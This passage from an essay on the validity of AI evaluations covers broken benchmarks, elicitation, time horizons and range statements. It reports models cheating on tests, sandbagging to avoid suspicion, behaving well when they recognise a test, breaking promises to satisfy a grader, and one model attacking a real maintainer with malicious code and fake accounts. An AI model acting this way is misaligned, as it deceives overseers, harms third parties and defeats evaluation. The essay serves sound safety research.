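Yet GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required an option that the task description did not specify, and in its written reasoning the model recalled that option from the project's release notes. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models from different companies, in up to 15 turns per task, to test what they had memorized. For some tasks, each model could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem, and Gemini 3 Flash could do so when given only the task's identification code.

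Over-strict tests lower the score and leaked answers raise it, but nobody can assume that the two cancel.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but in July it withdrew that recommendation too, as The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* reported. The new audit, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, covered 731 tasks. A review by AI agents, with a human making the final judgement, found 200 broken, and a separate review by engineers found 249. This time the auditors also looked for tests that let incomplete fixes pass, and the engineers found them in 9.4% of the tasks. The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro had climbed from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a system that solved every sound task would still have to pass about a third of the broken ones to reach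 80.3%.

Some models can look up the answers during a test, so they don't need to remember them. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a testing company, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories. When Epoch AI runs SWE-bench Verified, it deletes the part of the history that follows each problem report and cuts off network access.

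The assumption that a system hasn't seen the answers does not hold if the system can reproduce a reference solution from the task's name, or if its score drops clearly on newly written questions of the same kind. Failure to recite the answers is weaker evidence that the assumption holds, because a system may benefit from what it saw without being able to repeat it.

To check the grader, an evaluator should examine a sample of both passes and failures, and ask whether grading errors could move the score across the threshold. A system that can do 91% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified could score 75% if it were wrongly failed on all 82 tasks with faulty tests. So a score of 75% can't show that a system is below a threshold of 80%. A single wrongly recorded failure would overturn the Heron result.

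### Reviews of construct validity

A test can have stable wording, secret questions and a perfect grader, and still measure the wrong thing. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that a benchmark can give the same score each time while leaving out much of the ability it is meant to measure.

For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 articles that introduced benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. About 78% of the articles defined what they meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% of the articles offered evidence that their benchmark measured what it was meant to, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These percentages are rough, because two reviewers reading the same article agreed only moderately and the study left out benchmarks that companies had published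 without peer review.

Bean and colleagues also published a checklist, which recommends controlling for skills that a test requires but isn't meant to measure. About a fifth of the benchmarks required answers in a structured format that can itself be difficult for a model. An evaluator can test the format separately and allow retries, so that a misplaced bracket isn't mistaken for a lack of knowledge. The checklist also recommends choosing questions that represent the whole task. Mathematics exams taken without a calculator, for example, use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so success on them would not predict success with larger numbers.

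In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared how each benchmark ranked the models. Benchmarks of the same ability should rank models similarly (convergent validity), and benchmarks of different abilities should agree less (discriminant validity).

Many benchmarks failed one of these checks. Knowledge benchmarks agreed with reasoning benchmarks about as well as benchmarks within each group agreed with each other, so their scores give little reason to treat knowledge and reasoning as separate abilities. Benchmarks for refusing harmful requests, detecting unsafe content and avoiding bias often showed almost no agreement with other benchmarks said to measure the same thing. In a comparison across three abilities, using the same scoring format predicted similar rankings more strongly than testing the same ability did.

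BBQ is a test of social bias, and its accuracy score is often the only bias result that developers report for a new commercial model. A typical question mentions that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asks who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons poorly. Across the 53 models, BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average. A developer could therefore improve the score by making a model better at reasoning, without making it less biased.

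We can therefore treat the assumption that a benchmark measures the ability it is named for as out of range if its rankings follow tests of another ability more closely than tests of its own, until someone explains why. Desai and colleagues warn against reading more than this into how well benchmarks agree. Weak agreement may mean that "bias" covers several different things, and strong agreement may come from a general ability that helps with nearly everything. Some benchmarks pass this check, such as the tests for refusing harmful requests and for refusing harmless ones. They gave clearly distinct results, as their designers intended, even though models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones.

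The check needs scores from many models, and analysing individual questions needs results for each question. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that the lack of such results worsens validity problems. Desai and colleagues have released theirs, so the designer of a new benchmark can run some of the same models on it and compare the rankings. A test of dangerous abilities gives no ranking to compare if every model fails every task, as Heron did. Heron's evaluators would first have to find systems that can break into some of the 12 servers, then check whether those systems also do well on other hacking tests.

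## Checking that the test brought out what the system can and will do

Even if the practice servers measure hacking ability, Heron may have failed because the evaluators gave it poor tools or too little time, or because it deliberately performed below its ability.

A capability test assumes that the best performance evaluators can get from a system is close to its real ability. A behaviour test, which gives a system the chance to misbehave, assumes that it acts the same way under test as it would in use. *Investigating models for misalignment*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), also distinguishes between what models can do and whether they will misbehave.

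The assumption about ability has a rough counterpart in engineering, since a load test that stops short of the working load may miss a weakness. The assumption about behaviour has no counterpart for a steel beam, because the beam bends by the same amount under a given load whether it is in a laboratory test or supporting a floor. An AI system's output, however, can depend on anything in its input, including signs that someone is testing it.

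### Why weak elicitation is an unsafe error

Evaluators try a number of set-ups, each with its own prompts, tools and computing budget, and report the best result. Write s(e) for the system's success rate with set-up e. Then

max of s(e) over the set-ups tried ≤ max of s(e) over all possible set-ups

Trying another set-up can raise the highest score found but never lower it. Apart from chance and cheating, the evaluators can therefore only underestimate the system's ability. One success proves that the system can do the task, but a failure may mean only that nobody has found the right set-up yet.

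Running more attempts is the simplest form of elicitation. AISI ran a new version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview ten times on each of two simulated networks. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reports that the model completed one network six times and the other, which no model had completed before, three times. If the model's true success rate on the harder network is 30%, an evaluator would miss the ability 70% of the time with one attempt, 34% with three, and about 3% with ten.

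More computation can matter as much, as Kelly and colleagues found when they raised Claude Sonnet 5.5's reasoning setting.

Cheating leads to the opposite error, making a system look more capable than it is. AISI found that every model it tested for cheating tried to cheat, and that a model can appear to complete a difficult task when it has exploited the test. The models did not reliably admit to cheating when asked. So when extra effort to bring out what a system can do raises its score, evaluators have to check the new successes for cheating before they credit the system with more ability.

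How much elicitation is enough depends on the threat. For misuse, Barnett and Thiergart suggest that a developer can give its evaluators a version of the model without safety training and let them train it further, while the public gets only monitored access. The evaluators then have to get more out of the model than users can, rather than find its absolute limit. This advantage disappears if the developer publishes the model's weights, because anyone can then train it further. A system that might cause harm on its own has no user to compare with, so the evaluators have to get close to its true limit.

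### Reading an elicitation curve

Evaluators can test the assumption by measuring how the score changes as they put in more effort. Suppose Heron's evaluators add some easier servers, where Heron sometimes succeeds, and repeatedly double the computation allowed for each attempt. The table gives two invented outcomes.

| Computation per attempt | 1× | 2× | 4× | 8× | 16× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
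| Success rate, levelling off | 10% | 24% | 32% | 36% | 37% |
| Success rate, still rising | 10% | 17% | 26% | 39% | 54% |

In the bottom row, each doubling of the budget multiplies the odds of success, p/(1 − p), by 1.8. If that continues, a user who spends four times the evaluators' largest budget will succeed 79% of the time. This curve is evidence against the assumption for any user who can spend more than the evaluators did.

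The levelling curve supports the assumption, but the evaluators need a lot of data to be sure that it levels off. With 200 attempts at each budget, the measured rise of one point between the two largest budgets is compatible with a true rise of about ten. To estimate the rise to within three points, they would need about 2,000 attempts at each of those two budgets.

A curve that stays at zero is much less informative. A system that succeeds at 0.5% of attempts would fail all 60 of Heron's attempts about 74% of the time. If its odds of success also grew by a factor of 1.8 with each doubling of computation, 64 times the computation would raise its success rate to about 15%. The evaluators should therefore draw the curve using tasks the system can sometimes do, or score partial progress, and then argue that the harder task would behave similarly, which is a further assumption to list.

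A flat curve also covers only the kind of effort that the evaluators increased. Better tools or further training could still improve the results. A developer can check for this by giving a second team a fixed budget to beat the elicitation team's result without seeing its methods. It can also test those methods by having colleagues train models to hide abilities they are known to have. If the elicitation team recovers only half of the hidden abilities, its failure to find an ability in Heron is weak evidence that Heron lacks it.

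The hidden-ability exercise also matters because a system may underperform on purpose. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a case from Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos. The model had gained unauthorized access to the correct answers, and it deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Every capability test therefore assumes that the system is not holding back.

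### Replaying the July incident

In July 2026, AISI gave Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, a hacking exercise on a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the safeguards against hacking. In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real, unrelated software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept the code. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that a human rejected the code and that investigators found no real-world harm. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took actions outside the exercise that affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs.

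Mythos 5 had called the people it targeted "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the run to test whether Mythos 5 would have stopped if it had known these people were real. During long tasks, models periodically replace their history with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the malicious submission, replaced its misleading wording with neutral wording, and added up to 16 edits indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. They then let Mythos 5 continue for up to 50 turns. Another AI model made up the responses to its commands, and nothing reached the internet. Separately, they asked Mythos 5 direct questions about the maintainer.

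After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but even with all 16 edits it continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in 3 of 25 runs. The explicit ban therefore greatly reduced the attacks, which the facts alone had not done, although with so few runs the true rate with the ban could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that such a ban would normally appear in the instructions rather than in a summary, so the rate may differ there.

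An evaluator who had only asked Mythos 5 whether such an attack was acceptable would have reached the wrong conclusion about what it would do. Several other models, including GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, showed a similar gap between their answers and their actions, but its size depended on the question. When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, rather than whether an attack would harm someone, the gap was clear only for Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

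Mythos 5 also gave poor reasons for believing that the maintainer was simulated. One was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which is just as likely if the maintainer is a person who uses one. The longer an attack went on, the more often Mythos 5 answered that the maintainer was simulated. But when another model judged the results of Mythos 5's commands in 25 runs, it found that they suggested a real maintainer in 18. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and think it probably helps Mythos 5 complete the task.

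Evaluators have reason to take misbehaviour seriously even when the system wrote that it was in a simulation. The system might act differently in reality, but models sometimes write the same thing when the situation is real. At AISI, a system wrote it while attacking a real person. Järviniemi and colleagues also cite OpenAI's finding that models reasoned that they were in a simulation in 0.76% of its internal traffic from real use.

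### Fewer attacks, more recognition

To find out how common such attacks are, the researchers built 100 simulated scenarios and ran eight models through them. Each model had an allowed target and a record of failed attempts to reach it. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise and, when it did not, the main reason found in its written reasoning. These reasons are only a rough guide, because some runs contained more than one.

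| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

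A behaviour test assumes that the system had time to misbehave. The figure for Opus 4.8 is probably too low because the model reasoned at such length that it ran out of room in 153 of 200 runs. It created a fake identity in 27% of runs but influenced a human reviewer in only 6%, while for other models those two rates were closer together.

Anthropic's later models attacked far less than Mythos 5, but they also recognised the test far more often. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in an alignment test, a test of whether it behaves as intended, in only 2% of runs. When the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment test 45% of the time. The researchers could not tell whether the later models were better behaved or just better at noticing the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026)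 reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree on this.

Other tests of the same models give reason for caution. Anthropic investigated four incidents in which a misconfigured exercise had connected Claude models to the real internet. When it replayed such an incident in simulation, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5, eWeek reports. Anthropic and AISI counted different things, so their rates aren't directly comparable. Still, AISI's 0.3% would have been far too low as an estimate of how often Mythos 5.1 would behave dangerously in this simulation.

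For an assumption list, it matters exactly what the system has recognised. If it thinks its targets are simulated, it may do things that it would not do to real people, so the test overstates the danger. If it thinks someone is checking its conduct, it may behave better than usual, so the test understates the danger, which is an unsafe error. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra wrote that the results of its commands were fabricated. Its 32% could therefore be too high, although the attacks still broke the rules of the exercise as given.

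### Behaving well for the grader

During training, a model may learn to seek approval. In reinforcement learning, a grader, usually an automated process, scores the model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. The developer wants the model to do what the grader was built to reward. The model may instead learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that, which Højmark and colleagues call reward-seeking. As long as the grader rewards the right things, it is impossible to tell from the model's behaviour which of the two it has learned.

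To separate them, the researchers changed what models believed about the grader by training the models further on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts that treated the new belief as true. They did not put the belief in the prompt because a capable model might recognise it as a test.

They made two copies of each model. For one copy, the documents stated that the grader rewards a certain style of code while OpenAI's leadership wants the opposite style. For the other copy they reversed the preferences. Write G for the grader, D for the developer, f for the style and ¬f for its opposite, and let R be the rate at which a copy uses style f:

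gap = R(G wants f, D wants ¬f) − R(G wants ¬f, D wants f)

A positive gap means the model follows the grader's preference. The researchers needed the parties' preferences to conflict because in earlier trials, when the documents described only one party's preference, models inferred that the others shared it. A model could then have followed the grader to please the developer.

They checked the method on three models they had trained to please a known party. It identified the right party for all three on short programming tasks. On three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader instead. The researchers blame that model's training rather than the measurement, partly because the original model already favoured the grader.

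They then applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a training run without safety training. The gap in favour of the grader grew over the run, while the gaps between other parties changed much less. In another experiment, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish its task only by breaking the promise. A late version broke it 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

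An evaluator who saw only the 9% might have concluded that the late version was more honest than the early one. Both were intermediate versions, so the figures don't describe the o3 released to the public. But they show that a good result on a behaviour test can depend on what the model expects the grader to want.

### When identical outputs support opposite conclusions

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored 0% in AISI's scenarios. According to their written reasoning, GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because of practical obstacles and Opus 5.5 because the attack was out of bounds. If that reasoning is accurate, GPT-5.5 might attack wherever the obstacles are smaller, but Opus 5.5 would not. It would then be reasonable to make opposite decisions about where to use the two models, even though their scores are the same.

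Bayes' rule shows how general the problem is. Let A be the theory that a system behaves well because it respects limits, and B the theory that it behaves well because it thinks someone is checking. Then

odds of A over B after the test = odds before × P(results | A) / P(results | B)

If both theories predict good behaviour in the test, the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. Two people who disagreed about the system beforehand will disagree just as much afterwards, however many times they run the test. The same is true of capability tests. A system that has memorised the answers and one that understands the subject may both get full marks, but only the second will cope with new questions.

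The obvious way to decide between the theories is to run a test for which they predict different results. AISI had already run one on GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5, by replaying the July incident from a point where the attack was under way and many of the obstacles were gone. GPT-5.5 often continued the attack, and Opus 5.5 never did. AISI has also placed models partway into an act of sabotage. Mythos Preview actively continued it in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none.

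Researchers can also look inside the model. Højmark and colleagues describe a monitor of Opus 4.8's internal activity that found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. When researchers suppressed Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its reward fell, which is evidence that the representation was influencing what the model did.

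This reply works against a specific rival theory, but only if the new test doesn't rely on the assumption in dispute. Suppose theory B predicts an attack in 30% of runs when the system doesn't notice the test, and theory A predicts 1%. Twenty runs without an attack then favour A by about 1,000 to 1. But the runs might share some sign that gives the test away. Let r be the probability that they do and that the system notices:

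P(no attacks in 20 runs | B) = r + (1 − r) × 0.7²⁰

If r is 10%, the evidence favours A by only about 8 to 1, and if r is 50%, by less than 2 to 1. More runs of the same kind hardly help, because the ratio cannot exceed 1/r. Lowering r with more realistic tests is more useful, and so is changing the system's beliefs by training, as Højmark and colleagues did.

Internal evidence also rests on assumptions. A model's written reasoning may omit or misrepresent what drives its behaviour. In one of Anthropic's incidents, the company's monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's actions because the model's reasoning made them look legitimate. A monitor of internal activity can avoid that problem but may miss what it wasn't built to find, so researchers should first test it on models whose aims they know.

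There is always another theory that fits every result so far, including those from the model's internals. The same is true of steel, since past tests are consistent with a theory that it will stop obeying Hooke's law at some future date. Engineers can ignore such theories because they have a well-tested explanation of why steel stretches as it does. Nobody has a comparable explanation of why a language model behaves well, and the plausible alternatives are more varied than A and B. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motivations similar to reward-seeking are at least as plausible as reward-seeking itself and carry different risks. An evaluator should therefore name the theories that a test could have ruled out, since "the system behaves the same in use" is too broad for any test to support.

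In AISI's 300 runs, Opus 5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code. This gives a 95% upper bound of about 1% on the rate of attempts in such scenarios, or 3% if the three runs of each scenario count as one. Together with the replay, the runs are good evidence against the theory that only practical obstacles held the model back, but much weaker evidence against the theory that it behaved well because it recognised the test. The assumption list should give the range of this result as simulated hacking exercises, and mark the error as unsafe if the model made no attempts because it recognised the test. The sign of failure would be an attack in a setting that the model takes to be real.

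## Setting the range over which a result holds

The phrase "simulated hacking exercises" only roughly describes the range over which the Opus 5.5 result holds. A company that wants to leave the model running on its network overnight also needs to know which tools the model had in the test, how much computation it could use, and how long the result remains valid.

Aerospace engineers call a model anchored when it agrees well with real tests and they know where the agreement stops. An aerodynamic model might be anchored to wind tunnel data within 5%, for speeds from Mach 0.7 to 0.85 (70% to 85% of the speed of sound) and for angles between the wing and the oncoming air from −5° to +10°. At Mach 0.9 the model still produces a figure for lift, but the engineer has to treat it as an extrapolation.

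Separate limits for each variable can imply a wider range than the tests support. Suppose the engineers tested the full set of angles only at Mach 0.7, and tested higher speeds only at 0°. Mach 0.85 at +10° is then inside both limits, although no test was close to that combination. Likewise, an evaluator who tries every tool on one-hour tasks but only a command line on ten-hour tasks has no evidence about ten-hour tasks with every tool. The statement should list the combinations tested, or at least identify the ones that are missing.

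### A range statement for Heron

A result can't hold more widely than the assumptions behind it. The evaluator therefore goes down the range column of the assumption list and keeps only the conditions that satisfy every row. For Heron, the invented model that failed all 60 break-ins, that might give:

*With a command line, standard scanning tools and up to $20 of computation, Heron 1.0 gives a person without hacking training at most a 22% chance (95% bound) of breaking into a small company's file server on the first attempt. This covers flaws in the server's own software, on servers that their owners updated within the past year. The evaluators switched refusals off and made 60 attempts at 12 practice servers. The statement lapses on 1 September, or at the first change to the model or its tools.*

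Some of these limits can be numbers and others can't yet.

| Limit | Heron's entry | Can it be a number? |
|---|---|---|
| System version | Heron 1.0 | Engineers can check for an exact match, but can't measure how much a changed version differs |
| Tools | Command line, scanners | No, only a list |
| Computation and attempts | $20, one attempt | Yes |
| Task length | Not stated | Yes, roughly, in human working time |
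| Task type | Software flaws, recently updated servers | Not yet |
| Users | No hacking training | Partly, for example as years of experience |
| Safeguards | Refusals off | Only as a failure rate against known ways round them |
| Expiry | 1 September or first change | The date is, the event isn't |

When a number sets the limit of a range, the user of a result can tell how far outside it a new case lies. If the limit is Mach 0.85, for example, a case at Mach 0.9 is 0.05 beyond it. There is no agreed scale of distance between tasks, so nobody can say how far a hospital's server is from 12 practice servers. For task type, the evaluator has to name the features that matter and treat any case that lacks one of them as outside the range.

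### The curve behind METR's time horizon

Task length is the limit that evaluators have worked hardest to quantify. METR's time horizon is the length of the tasks that a model completes half the time, measured by how long they take people. It is often mistaken for how long a model can work on its own, but METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

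Write t for the time a task takes a person, h for the model's time horizon and β for how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR fits this curve to the model's successes and failures:

p(success) = σ(β (ln h − ln t))

Here σ is the same S-shaped function as in item response theory. When t equals h, the model succeeds half the time. For any other success rate p, the matching task length is

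t_p = h (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

In March 2026, METR (2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.6's 50% time horizon at about 12 hours and its 80% horizon at about 70 minutes, which implies a β of roughly 0.6. The formula also gives a 99% horizon of about 20 seconds, but this number is worthless. According to METR (2026), measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them broken. If 2% were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

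These figures come from 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest took one second and the longest took between 20 and 30 hours. Each task was self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks.

METR measures human times by paying professionals with about five years' experience to do the tasks as fast as they can, then taking the geometric mean of the successful attempts. These people start with no knowledge of the project, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the code might need much less time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) points out that METR had no usable timings for 29% of the tasks and relied on an expert's estimate instead. Both the timings and the expert estimates are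 noisy. METR estimates that 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four.

The time a task takes humans is also an imperfect guide to how difficult it is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian refitted METR's data for 26 AI systems without METR's assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. METR's assumption held up fairly well outside the 2 to 30 minute range.

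The horizon applies only to the kind of task METR tested. With the same method, METR found similar horizons for mathematics but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight. On a set of freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success, even though price should track the hours a job takes. The METR researcher who cites this result still doesn't know why.

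GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying helps only with that last third, so an evaluator can't assume that each further attempt has an independent 50% chance of success.

### When a system outgrows the test

By March, Opus 4.6 was near the upper limit of METR's task set. The set had no tasks over 30 hours to fix the long-task end of the fitted curve, so results on short tasks strongly influenced the curve's position. METR showed this by editing the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, which lowered the model's time horizon from 12 hours to 9. Failures on very easy tasks had forced the curve to be shallow, and a shallower curve falls to 50% success at a longer task length.

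The same fit gives Opus 4.6 a 22% chance of success on a 100-hour task, although METR had never tested it on one. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, reports a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the model's horizon, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) she doesn't take the 12-hour estimate literally. When METR left out publicly available tasks, the estimate dropped to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because this removed a handful of research tasks on which Opus 4.6 did very well.

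In May, METR added a warning that horizon measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. This is a proper range limit, which METR could raise only by building longer tasks. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

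The doubling time is less sensitive than any single horizon to errors in the human times. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), carried the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the differences between people would raise or lower each horizon by a factor of 2.3. If all the human times are too long by the same factor, every horizon is too long by that factor, but the doubling time doesn't change because the factor cancels when one horizon is divided by another.

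Errors from the choice of tasks don't cancel out as fully. When METR enlarged its task set in January, its time-horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, although the models themselves hadn't changed. METR (2026) reports that the estimated doubling time since 2024 also fell, from 109 days to 89. A statement of the range over which a result holds should therefore name the version of the test as well as the version of the system.

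The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's mathematics test, was about 5% when it opened in July 2025. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. On a curve like METR's, a better model has higher odds of success on each problem. Doubling the odds raises a score of 50% to 67%, which is easy to see, but raises a score of 97.6% only to 98.8%, a gain of about half a problem on a test of 50.

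A score near the ceiling still supports the claim that a model is at least as able as the score indicates, but it can't show that the model is below some higher threshold, just as a bathroom scale at its 150-kilogram limit can't show that the crate on it weighs less than 200.

### From the test to its use

Raman and colleagues reanalysed a 2025 medical study by Bean and others, which found a 61-point gap between the models' accuracy in the test and that of the people who consulted them. The more worrying result for a hospital is that people who had a model to consult did no better than people who had none.

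Raman and colleagues sort the assumptions behind such gaps into two types. Task assumptions are about whether the test resembles the conditions of use. They accounted for 31 of the 61 points, and developers can check them against records of real conversations. Outcome assumptions are about whether the test measures the outcome that ultimately matters, and researchers can check them only by observing people.

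They recommend testing the task assumptions first, improving the model or the test where performance drops sharply, and then running behavioural studies or randomised trials for the outcome assumptions that matter most. This order saves money because collecting conversations costs less than running trials. But a developer who stops after the first stage should state that the result covers only the model's answers, not the outcomes that follow.

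Time horizons have a similar gap. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the length of tasks that AI completes at an 80% success rate on tests with the length it completes at the same rate inside OpenAI and Google. The test-based figures were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. These ratios are rough, partly because the test-based figures are estimates converted from another index of ability. Still, METR gives a reason to expect a gap in this direction. Tasks that software can grade can also be used for training, and developers train their models heavily on them, so tests made of such tasks tend to overstate the models' ability.

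A time horizon measured on automatically graded work also doesn't cover tasks that call for judgement. In its November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

An evaluator who wants to rule out misuse can treat these gaps as conservative errors only where attackers' work is as messy as engineers' work. Some of it is less messy, since checking whether a break-in succeeded is often as easy as checking whether a program runs.

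### From this system to the next one

A developer may want the range to include models it hasn't built yet. The assumptions Barnett and Thiergart list for such claims include accurate forecasts and a sufficient gap between the warning sign and the danger.

Forecasts of AI progress have been poor, and most of the errors have been underestimates, which is the unsafe direction. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions, including his own. He had expected AI to reach 32% on FrontierMath as a whole by the end of 2026, which was more than most forecasters expected. It reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, he forecast 23% by the end of 2026, but the best score was already 53% at the end of 2025. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record on geopolitical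 questions, underestimated progress the most.

Surveys of specialists also did badly. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an unsolved mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI system's computer-checked solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem. Todd had put the chance of that by the end of 2027 at 7%, partly because he expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and making new discoveries. This was an assumption about the range over which FrontierMath results hold, and it erred on the unsafe side by underestimating what AI could do.

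Not every forecast was too low. Todd's prediction for the leading companies' revenue may prove too high, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic about capabilities. Cotra's forecast is harder to judge. In January she gave a median of 24 hours for the longest time horizon at the end of 2026, with a 60% chance that it would fall between 15 and 40 hours. By March she thought this was much too conservative. In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported 27 hours, only a little above her median, but on a different set of tasks.

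Todd traces his early errors partly to how he read scores. A rise from 2% to 4% is about as large as one from 10% to 20%, because both roughly double the odds of success, but he had treated it like a rise from 10% to 12%. An evaluator watching a dangerous-capability test for warning signs can make the same mistake and dismiss the early rise as noise.

How large a gap is sufficient depends on the pace of progress. Suppose a developer treats a time horizon of 10 hours as the warning sign and one of 80 hours as dangerous. With a doubling time D, the time between them is

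D × log₂(80/10) = 3D

At METR's older trend of one doubling every six to seven months, that is about 20 months. At 3.6 months it is about 11.

The developer gets less than the full 11 months. A measured horizon can easily be wrong by a factor of two, so a model measured at just under 10 hours may actually be at 20. New models also arrive in jumps. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5 and raised the measured horizon from about 5 hours to about 12. The same proportional jump from 20 hours would reach 48. The developer would then see the warning with less than one doubling, or under three months, left before 80 hours. In that time, METR needs at least one to two weeks to run its tests, and the developer still has to build the safeguards.

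This arithmetic assumes that danger depends only on time horizon and that the doubling time stays the same. Both belong on the assumption list. If the doubling time shortens again, the developer has to move the warning sign further from the danger or test more often.

### When an old result lapses

Some findings still hold after changes that invalidate others. For example, if a system has broken into a practice server, giving it another tool doesn't undo that success, but if it has failed, another tool may be enough for it to succeed. Findings about behaviour are the most likely to stop holding, since almost any change to the system or its surroundings might alter how it acts.

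| Change | "It can do this" | "It can't do this" | "It behaves well" |
|---|---|---|---|
| New version of the model | Repeat a few runs | Lapses | Lapses |
| New tool, or more computation than in the test | Stands | Lapses | Lapses |
| More skilled or more persistent users | Stands | Lapses | Lapses |
| Someone publishes a better way of prompting | Stands | Lapses | Lapses |
| Weaker safeguards | Stands | Stands only if the test ran without them | Stands only if the test ran without them |
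| New kind of task or setting | Doesn't cover it | Doesn't cover it | Doesn't cover it |
| Leaked answers or a fault in the test | Recheck successes | Recheck failures | Recheck the grading |

When a result lapses, nobody may rely on it until someone rechecks it, but the recheck needn't repeat the whole test. For a claim that a model can't do something, evaluators can start with the tasks the old version came closest to completing. If the new version completes one that the claim covers, the old result is void. If it makes no more progress than before, they can extend the result to the new version for a limited time and add the assumption that these tasks would have revealed an improvement.

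Evaluators should correct old results when their method of analysis changes, even if the model and tasks stay the same. In March METR fixed a mistake in its curve fitting, and its time horizon estimates for recent models fell by up to 20%. Anyone who had compared the earlier figures with a threshold needed to repeat the comparison.

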